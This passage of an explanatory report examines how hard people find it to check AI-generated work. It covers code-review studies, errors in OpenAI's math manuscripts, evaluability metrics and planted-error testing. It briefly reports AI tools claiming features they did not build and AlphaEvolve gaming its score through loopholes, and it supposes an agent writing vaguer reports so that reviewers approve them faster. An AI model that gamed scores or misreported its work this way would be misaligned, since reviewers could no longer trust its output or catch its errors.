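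Keles, a blogger on software verification, points out that a machine checks only the facts somebody chose to state, and that two people would choose different ones. Machine checking still makes the reviewer's job much shorter in mathematics, because she can check a statement and its definitions, perhaps a page long, instead of a hundred-page proof. But if the definitions are new or very technical, checking even that page may require an expert.

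A correct theorem may also be old or unimportant. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had located existing solutions that the maintainer of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. When OpenAI announced ten further results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, which requires knowing the literature, or whether it is important.

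There is less reason to trust the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because a sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. The company revised 14 more. It said it had found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

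By late November, more than half of the main results still lacked a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that unformalised results may have faults. For now, a reader has reason to treat each unformalised result as a claim awaiting review, even if most turn out to be true.

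Some AI-generated mathematics papers are hard to review. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an account by Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University. A senior colleague of hers picked out a paper on a problem he had long found interesting, and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a journal referee. His difficulty is weak evidence about whether the theorem is true, because a clearer paper could have contained the same argument.

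### The task and the form of the output

Cook's primes show how much the way a claim is presented can affect how hard it is to check. Suppose someone claims that a 2,000-digit number is the product of two primes. Nobody knows a practical way to confirm this in general from the number alone. If the two primes are written beside it, a computer can confirm the claim in seconds.

The difficulty of checking therefore depends partly on the task and partly on how the output is presented. The board cannot verify today whether a Warsaw office will make money, however the page is laid out, because that depends on customers and competitors over several years. Finding the source of a sales figure is difficult mainly because of the presentation, and a link to the right row would remove most of the work.

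Most real checks mix the two. An agent could list the topics it searched and the sources it set aside, which would help the director spot some omissions. But if the agent never came across the subsidy, the list would not include it. A translation beside each Polish source would let her read it, but she would still have to judge whether the source was any good.

Interface design can change only the form. Wei observes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a set of tests. Someone other than the reviewer can do this work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to produce a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying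 it took another 17. A market report doesn't need anything that elaborate. The agent already has the table open when it copies a figure, so it could record the row with only a little more computing.

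## What studies have measured

Review is easiest to measure in software. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before someone merges them into the shared program. The system records who wrote and reviewed each pull request, what comments reviewers left and how long it all took. Few offices keep similar records for reports or contracts, so the evidence on documents is thinner and relies more on people's own estimates of their time.

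### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

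The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. To account for this, a study by He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been. Developers decided for themselves when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. One stricter version of the method found no statistically significant gain from starting to use AI, though He and colleagues think it understates an effect that grows with use.

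The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The company handled most of the extra volume with AI reviewers, which check code before a person does or in place of a person. The AI reviewers covered about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The table converts these rounded shares into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

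| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers, so the increase came mainly from adding reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the median number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code, since a good change may need no comment. That uncertainty does not apply to the last row, where the number grew ninefold.

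After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so rework probably didn't cause the delay.

At this company, He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of pull requests were finished, counting from the first edit. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests together, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped thorough human review. The company doubled its merged pull requests despite the review queue, but it gave up some of the review.

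He and colleagues looked for signs that this had let bad code through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how often developers normally opened new features and bug fixes, the researchers found that developers were about as likely to open one as the other in the week after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But if the share of faulty pull requests holds steady while the total grows, there are still more faults. They estimate that AI use raised the number of reversals per developer to 1.4 times its earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share not merged rose from 9% to 15%.

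None of these measures counts outages, security holes or code that will be hard to change in two years. The company was also an unusually good place to use AI, because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. He et al. regard its gains as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

### From code written to software released

A merged pull request is not yet a usable product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared the two groups 21 to 30 weeks later. Autocomplete tools suggest code as a developer types, while the agents in the table edit whole files under the developer's supervision.

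| What the researchers counted | Change with autocomplete | Change with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | +10% | +20% |

Almost every step towards a finished product reduces the gain. Demirer and colleagues also studied agents that work without supervision. The effects of all three kinds of tool add up to a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. A fairer comparison leaves out the unsupervised agents, which add nothing to the 30% because they cannot publish a release themselves. Without them, commits rise by about 140%.

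Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage needs some human effort. Suppose that one stage produces *A* times as much as before, while people put the same effort into the next stage. The output of the next stage then grows by a factor of

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the share of the next stage's output that depends on material from the previous stage, and *σ* measures how easily extra material can substitute for human effort. *σ* is zero if the two are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

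The values that fit the autocomplete results best are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which make *ρ* equal to −3. With autocomplete, developers changed 3.28 times as many lines. From that figure, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. From the predicted 1.54, it predicts 1.30 times as many commits, compared with a measured 1.36. After three more steps, it predicts 1.09 times as many releases, compared with a measured 1.10.

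The formula also limits the gain. As *A* grows, *A*⁻³ shrinks towards zero and the result approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Amdahl's law similarly limits how much a job can be sped up.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose two numbers to match only five results. The supervised agents also exceeded the ceiling, with a 187% increase in files. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also doing some of the work at later stages, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if agents take over more of that work.

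The model doesn't show how much of the missing output is due to review, because its "human effort" also includes coordination and design decisions, and none of the six measures in the table is time spent reviewing. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output, since a team that publishes an update every month can put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often. The effect on releases was still growing gradually over the 30 weeks, so a longer study might find a larger one.

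Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores to see whether people used the extra software. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Yet the combined use of all the apps released in a given month was no higher in their first three months than it had been for earlier, smaller groups.

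Other estimates of how much AI adds to programming vary widely. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) examined more than 30 million commits and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. They estimated that this increased code contributions by only 3.6%. Both estimates can be true if developers would otherwise have written most of that code themselves.

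At the other extreme, the AI company Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. Using several standard economic models, he estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. He assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

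### METR's trials with open-source developers

The studies described so far compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, or compare AI users' work with their own earlier work, so something other than AI could explain the results. METR avoided this problem by running a randomised trial in early 2025, but the tools it tested are now long out of date. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. They used a simulated coin toss to decide, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI.

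In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. They had expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed they had saved 20%.

The researchers also recorded the developers' screens and labelled what they were doing at intervals of about ten seconds. In the 74 usable recordings, developers with access to AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

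Review time alone doesn't account for the slowdown. A task that needs 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. Reviewing takes 9% of that time, or about 11 minutes, so the task would still take 8 minutes longer with AI if the developer reviewed nothing. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure from the recordings to the whole trial. Time spent requesting a suggestion is also wasted when the developer rejects it. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for several other causes, such as the projects' size and complexity and the developers' familiarity with them, which left AI less to contribute.

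The 9% figure is a poor guide to reviewing the work of current agents. The developers knew the code extremely well and often saw AI suggestions in small pieces as they worked. A reviewer who receives a finished pull request from an agent has to understand all of it at once, perhaps in a part of the program they have never worked on.

METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers from the original trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new developers 4% faster. Neither estimate rules out a slowdown, since the 95% ranges run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

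METR itself doesn't trust these figures. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. These choices removed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. It also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on something else while their agents ran and could not say how long each task had taken.

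Asking people how much AI helps them avoids these practical problems but is prone to the same error as in the first trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier finding about how badly people judge this.

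### Documents and other professional work

*GDPval* provides the best-known estimate of savings in professional work outside programming. Its tasks cover 44 occupations and come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The savings, discussed with the cost model, allow for expert review and for redoing failed drafts, but they are calculated, whereas Zeinali and colleagues compared recorded times.

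Studies that measure only drafting report far larger time savings. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that AutoIND, a system that drafts parts of the applications drug companies file before testing a new medicine on people, cut drafting time by about 97%. That figure doesn't cover the time medical writers still have to spend clarifying the emphasis, correcting the terminology and making sure nothing is missing. If drafting took 60 hours of a hypothetical 100-hour job, a 97% cut would shorten the whole job to about 42 hours. The writers would finish about 2.4 times faster, while someone who saw only the drafting figure might expect about 33 times.

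Kashif Imteyaz, Saiph Savage and colleagues measured how far a reviewer can rely on an AI tool's account of its own work. They gave 24 interface design tasks to five AI tools and checked every concrete claim the tools made about the resulting 120 interfaces, such as a promise to add a dark mode switch. Nielsen (2026) reports in *UX Roundup* that 25% of the promised features were missing or incomplete in the finished code, as were 34% of the interactive ones, such as booking steps and error handling.

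Nielsen notes that a bad colour scheme is visible as soon as the page opens, but a missing error message stays hidden until something goes wrong. A reviewer who reads the tool's summary and glances at the screen would therefore miss many of the failures. The researchers limited the tools to basic web code and one attempt per task, which may have made the results worse. They measured broken promises, but not how long people took to find them.

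Besides reviewing AI output, office workers appear to lose time moving and reconciling data. Workday, a business software company, surveyed 6,100 professionals in 2026. According to Nielsen, 61% said AI shortened their tasks, but 30% spent at least seven hours a week copying information between programs and reconciling data. Only 27% had connected AI directly to their main work processes.

Workday sells software that connects such systems, so it benefits from the finding, as Nielsen notes. The answers are also workers' own estimates. Still, the survey plausibly describes extra work that is easy to mistake for review. If the sales director spends an hour moving figures from the heat-pump report into her company's planning spreadsheet, she hasn't checked whether any of them are right.

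### Research papers

Few people know enough about any one scientific question to judge well whether a paper answers it. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) got qualified reviewers by giving AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, then asking the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

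The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Faster review would not have helped, because the work itself was inadequate. Recognizing this took reviewers who had already spent a long time on the same problem, an advantage ordinary reviewers would not have had. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own.

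Kirgis and colleagues used the original authors partly because they consider ordinary peer review overstretched and unreliable. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects peer review to get worse, arguing that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Since length and polish no longer signal careful work, he proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. In the long run, he expects AI to both write and review the papers.

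Kostakos makes an argument but doesn't count submissions. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts show that a company can produce papers on this scale, but not that a single author could.

Complaints from programmers are better documented. A paper by He and colleagues cites research in which developers describe reviewing AI output as "an endless stream of AI slop". It also cites a study by Xu and colleagues, which found that the added code concentrates maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. If that is typical, averages such as a doubling in pull requests understate the load on those reviewers.

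### Why output rises faster than results

In most of these studies, the amount of code or text rises much faster than anything a customer would notice. Slow review is one possible reason. The extra output may also be hard to fit into existing systems, have little value, or face too little demand.

He et al. have the most direct evidence for slow review. They found that AI-written pull requests were delayed after a person had started reviewing them, and that the queue for thorough review stayed slower than before even after the company had diverted much of its work elsewhere. Weak customer demand can't easily explain a delay at that point. Reviewers also left more comments on the AI-written code, which is some evidence that they weren't putting it off as unimportant.

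That evidence is about what happens before merging. It doesn't show that review held back the company's products, because the number of merged pull requests doubled anyway and He and colleagues had no release records.

Data from the same company provide some evidence that new code is hard to fit into old systems. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could not be distinguished from zero. METR's 2025 slowdown also occurred in large, mature projects. But old code is hard to review as well as to change, because an edit in one place can break something far away. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so He and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of age from that of technology.

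He and colleagues also tested whether developers had reached the target with trivial work. Pull requests got larger, so developers had not split the same work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer rose to 2.1 times their earlier level, bug fixes to 2.6 times, and routine maintenance to 1.9 times. These figures suggest that the extra work was not mostly filler. But the researchers sorted pull requests by title, and some of the added fixes may have repaired faults in code that AI had just written. Nobody measured whether customers wanted the new features.

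App store data are stronger evidence of low value or weak demand. The share of new iPhone and iPad apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. These apps were already on sale, so a queue for review cannot explain why so few people use them. The additional apps may be poor, possibly because their makers reviewed and tested them too little, or they may be as good as earlier ones but hard to find among so many others. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

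Lack of users is a less natural explanation for the earlier gap between commits and releases, because that gap appears before the public sees the product. Developers could still hold back a release because they expect nobody to want it. They may also be putting more changes into each release.

A company could distinguish between these explanations by giving all its teams the same AI tools, assigning extra reviewers to some teams at random, and tracking the work through to customers. If the teams with extra reviewers released more work that customers used, review had been limiting them. If they merged better code but released no more, the company would have to look at later steps, such as integration, or at what its customers want.

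## Evaluability as a measure of usability

A company whose reviewers cannot keep up can hire more of them, or change its software so that each review takes less time and lets fewer mistakes through. If it changes the software, its designers need a way to tell whether the change worked. Nielsen proposed evaluability for this purpose in *Intent by Discovery*, published on 26 March 2026. It is one of six measures that he wants designers of AI products to use in place of older ones. The questions in the last column are examples.

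| Older measure | Nielsen's replacement | Question about the heat-pump report |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverability | Intent capture | Did the agent work out which customers the director meant? |
| Error prevention | Clarification quality | Did it ask about them before starting, or did it guess? |
| Time to learn | Ease of delegation | Is she comfortable handing over the whole report? |
| Execution efficiency | Verification efficiency, or evaluability | How quickly and accurately can she tell whether the report meets her goal? |
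| Visibility of system status | Execution transparency | Can she see what the agent takes her to want, and what it will do next? |
| User satisfaction | Trust calibration | Does she rely on the agent as much as its reliability justifies? |

Redesigning the screen won't improve all six measures equally. Intent capture, or whether the agent correctly interprets a vague request, depends largely on the model, so a team could improve it by switching to a better model without changing anything the director sees. Evaluability depends much more on how the work is presented to her, which designers control. Nielsen wants designers to present it so that she doesn't have to check every detail.

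### What the classic measures miss

In August 2025, Nielsen recommended four standard measures to beginners, following the usability consultants Jeff Sauro and Jim Lewis. The measures are completion rate, time on task and two short questionnaires.

Completion rate is the share of attempted tasks that users finish successfully. If someone tries to book a flight on a website, an observer can see whether they get the right ticket. But when the agent finishes and sends the director 12,000 words, nobody knows whether it succeeded until someone checks them.

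Time on task has a similar problem. Suppose the director contributes only one sentence, which she types in 20 seconds whether the agent returns a sound report or a useless one. The time until the report arrives mostly measures the computer's speed. The time until she accepts it includes her review, but a four-minute review could mean that the report was easy to check or that she barely looked at it. Sauro and Lewis recommend time on task mainly for comparing different designs for the same task. Review time can also be used to compare designs, as long as someone counts the mistakes that reviewers miss.

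Nielsen would divide errors into slips by the user and misinterpretations by the system. The director makes a slip if she types 2021 when she means 2031. If she writes "factories" and the agent covers private homes, the agent has misinterpreted her. An observer can spot many slips by watching her work, but has to read the report to find the misinterpretations.

Questionnaires are least reliable when the user has missed something. The Single Ease Question asks people, right after a task, to rate how easy it was from 1 to 7. Ratings run high, so a design needs an average above 5.5 to rank in the top half. Nielsen's explanation is that people tend to be polite and often don't realise they are using a design badly. A director who has accepted a report without noticing a wrong sales figure has no reason to rate the task as harder than one who has accepted a correct report.

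Nielsen also wants "time-to-correct" to become a central measure. He doesn't define it, but it presumably means how long a user takes to correct a mistake, which was five minutes per wrong claim in the cost model. That time is counted only from when the director finds the mistake, so an interface could score very well on time-to-correct even if most mistakes went unnoticed.

### The best representation for judging

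Hannah Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, quotes Nielsen's advice on how to make output easier to evaluate: "show the user the best representation for judging what the AI produced." For a data analysis, she suggests plotting some of the results, and for a summary of recent research, adding quotations and links to the papers.

The advice comes from Nielsen's *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects* (4 June 2026), which discusses a Google DeepMind study of 11 outside mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and scores thousands of programs in search of better mathematical constructions. Many found the programs a poor basis for judging the mathematics. For one type of problem, the agent had to connect 30 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a four-sided loop. The interface drew the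 network, so a mathematician could inspect the construction without reading code.

Nielsen generalises from this to other work, suggesting, for example, that reviewers of a strategy might need to see its assumptions and trade-offs. The mathematicians' experience supports the advice, but he reports no comparison of how quickly or accurately they judged a construction from the drawing and from the code.

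Evaluability is also an expert's proposal, and *Intent by Discovery* reports no test of it. Nielsen's list of unanswered questions, *76 Open Research Questions in AI Usability* (August 2026), includes what share of AI errors users detect and what prompts them to check. He suspects that users rarely check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) also finds little research on how everyday users check results, though it cites several interfaces that improved error detection or speed.

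Software developers have reached a similar view from practice. hamel.dev's *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* argues that when an AI product is hard to evaluate, that is a sign of a flaw in the product. Its example of an easier product to evaluate is a data-analysis notebook that lists the agent's assumptions, its database queries and whatever the agent could not verify. Nobody appears to have scored a range of products for evaluability and tested whether those with higher scores led to better decisions.

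### Explainability, auditability, testability and trust

Evaluability overlaps with several better-known ideas, but they can come apart.

An explainable system gives reasons for what it did. Suppose the agent truthfully explains that it chose one of two forecasts because a government agency had published it, but then copied the number wrongly. The explanation won't help the director notice the error, and a sensible explanation can even make her check less carefully. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified accepting it by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable.

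An auditable system keeps records that let an investigator work out later what happened. A log of 4,000 page visits and calculations might let an auditor trace every figure in the heat-pump report within a week. But the director has to decide that afternoon, so the report can be fully auditable and still very hard for her to evaluate.

Output is testable if someone can write a procedure, usually a program, that passes or fails it. Nobody can write a test for whether a logo suits a family bakery, but the baker may know within seconds.

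Trust is the user's belief that the system will do its job. If an agent's last 200 reports on similar markets proved accurate, the director may be right to trust the next one even though she has no practical way to check it.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee has used "evaluability" since the 1990s in a different sense, to mean how easily people can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. Few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another dictionary with 10,000. He studies how people choose between options, whereas Nielsen's term is about checking work against a goal.

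### Measuring it with planted errors

To measure how well people catch mistakes, a researcher needs to know where the mistakes are, and the surest way is to plant them. She could start with a heat-pump report that experts have checked thoroughly. In a copy, she doubles the 2025 sales figure, deletes the paragraph about the subsidy and changes a growth rate so that two chapters disagree. She then assigns reviewers at random to one of two interfaces, gives everyone the same altered report and records:

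- the time each reviewer takes to decide
- the share of planted errors the reviewer catches
- the share of sound claims the reviewer wrongly rejects
- the reviewer's confidence in each decision, for comparison with how often the decisions were right.

People's confidence matches their accuracy if they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, but if they are right only 60% of the time, the interface leaves them overconfident.

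The choice of planted errors affects the result. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions of information. People may be better at spotting deletions, but a test that contained only altered figures could make an interface look safer than it is. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, so a system could have improved its score by objecting to more things.

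In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had an AI system score teaching videos from 1 to 5, then planted errors by changing some of the scores by at least two points. They asked 12 people with teaching experience how far they agreed with each score. The participants were warned that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

Dong and colleagues excluded 8 of the 34 altered scores from the analysis because experts had reached no clear consensus on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This screening ensures that a reviewer who accepts an altered score has made a mistake. It also removes errors like the missing subsidy.

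One reviewer is far too few for such a test. If she catches 6 of 12 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate is about 21% to 79%.

### Sensitivity and bias

A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting every claim. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell wrong claims from sound ones and how readily they reject claims in general.

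According to the theory, every claim makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong claims make her more suspicious on average, but some sound claims look more suspicious to her than some wrong ones. She rejects a claim when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Her sensitivity is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong claims and of sound ones, measured in standard deviations. Her bias depends on where she sets the threshold.

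If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and sound claims, two rates are enough to calculate these quantities. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong claims she rejects, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sound claims she rejects.

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer with a *d′* of zero can't tell wrong claims from sound ones. A positive *c* means a reviewer leans towards accepting claims.

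Suppose a team tests two interfaces for the heat-pump report, with its 12 wrong claims and 138 sound ones. A reviewer spends 20 seconds per claim with the quick interface and a minute with the thorough one. The table also includes a warier reviewer who uses the quick interface. The times and counts are assumptions.

| | Quick interface | Quick interface, warier reviewer | Thorough interface |
|---|---|---|---|
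| Time spent checking | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Wrong claims caught | 6 of 12 (50%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Sound claims rejected | 7 of 138 (5%) | 23 of 138 (17%) | 7 of 138 (5%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.64 | 1.64 | 3.02 |
| Bias (*c*) | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Escaped errors | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The warier reviewer catches three more errors but also rejects 16 more sound claims. Her sensitivity is the same, so she is no better at telling errors from sound claims. A banner warning that AI makes mistakes might have this effect, and a team that counted only the errors caught would think it had improved the interface.

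The thorough interface helps the reviewer tell wrong claims from sound ones, but checking takes three times as long. It ranks first on sensitivity, but reviewers catch more errors per hour with the quick interface (7.2 versus 4.4). To choose between them, the company has to put a price on missed errors.

Suppose that every rejected claim takes five minutes to deal with, whether it was wrong or sound. Checking, plus dealing with the rejected claims, then takes 115 minutes with the quick interface, which leads to 13 rejections, and 240 minutes with the thorough one, which leads to 18. The extra 125 minutes prevent five escaped errors, at 25 minutes each. The company should choose the quick interface if an escaped error would cause less than 25 minutes of later work, and the thorough one if it would cause more, as it probably would in a report for the board.

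Even this calculation assumes that every error does the same amount of harm and that the reviewer has enough time. If the board meets in three hours and she needs 50 minutes to read the report, she can finish in time only with the quick interface.

Researchers who collect ratings can estimate sensitivity without choosing a threshold, as Dong and colleagues did with the teachers' agreement ratings. Given one altered score and one accurate score, each picked at random, the teachers would agree less with the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

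### Studies that measured time and accuracy together

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check solutions to school mathematics problems. Some students read plain text, while others used one of three interactive formats. The most successful format displayed the steps as a diagram that students could go through one step at a time. Students who used it judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for plain text. They took 58 seconds per solution, while students reading plain text took 65, but this difference was not statistically significant.

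Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The accuracy figures therefore can't show whether the diagram made students better at telling right solutions from wrong ones or just more likely to reject any solution.

Zhou and colleagues also asked students to identify the faulty step. Students found it 85.2% of the time with the diagram and 66.1% with plain text. This is better evidence that the diagram helped, because the faulty step is much harder to guess. However, the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three.

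Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In their final study, 12 employees of a large technology firm each judged eight answers from an agent that browses the web. They saw the ordinary record of the agent's steps for four answers and, for the other four, a new interface that added a checklist of the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence.

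| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Sound answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the third and fourth rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. They show that the whole gain in accuracy came from people rejecting fewer correct answers. With the new interface, people missed just as many wrong answers, but when they caught one, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. With so few participants, the differences in time and overall accuracy could easily be due to chance.

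Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the agent's task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have hidden a difference between the two designs. Several participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, so people might miss more errors with either design outside the study.

### When a good score misleads

If Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had recorded only speed and confidence, their new interface would have looked better on both measures. Nielsen's definition avoids this problem because it requires people to be accurate as well as quick. But accuracy takes much more work to measure than time, because someone has to prepare material with known errors. A company that wants to avoid this work may record only how fast people approve the output, which would give a very high score to an interface with an "Approve all" button that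 lets them skip checking.

Output can also look easier to check than it is. The checklist in the new interface showed a green tick beside each completed requirement. The researchers filled it in from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks added to people's misplaced confidence. In the heat-pump report, a link after every figure could be just as misleading if some of the linked pages didn't contain the figure.

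This problem could get worse if a company trained its agent to produce reports that reviewers approve quickly. Nielsen describes how AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting a loophole, such as redefining what "length" meant in a program. A report-writing agent could shorten reviews by replacing "sales rose 14% in 2025" with "sales are growing strongly", which would leave the director with less to check but give the board less information.

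A planted-error test can expose misleading links if some of the false claims come with convincing links. It is worse at exposing vagueness, because a vague report contains fewer claims that a reviewer could show to be wrong. Someone has to judge separately whether the report contains what the board needs to know.

Visual polish may have a similar effect. Nielsen predicts that people will trust the same AI answers more in a polished interface than in a plain one, but leaves this for others to test. A team could do so by planting the same errors in both versions.

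Finally, a score applies only to people like those who took the test. A heat-pump engineer might notice a doubled sales figure without opening a source, while the director would need the link. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study could have solved the school problems themselves, so their results may not apply to a director checking a market she doesn't know. Even people with similar jobs can disagree about what helps. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to rank four ways of displaying an agent's work, at least one person ranked each display first and another ranked it last.

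A company should therefore test the people who will do the reviewing, and report results for experts and novices separately. If experts worked best from the raw tables and novices from an annotated summary, a company that looked only at the overall average could choose a design that suits only one group.

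## Showing the plan before the work starts

The director never told the agent that her company sells heat pumps to factories. The agent assumed the heat pumps were for private homes, and she could discover this only by reading the finished report. A plan display gives her a chance to catch the mistake earlier, because the agent shows what it intends to do and she approves or edits the plan before any work starts.

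### What the user sees before the run

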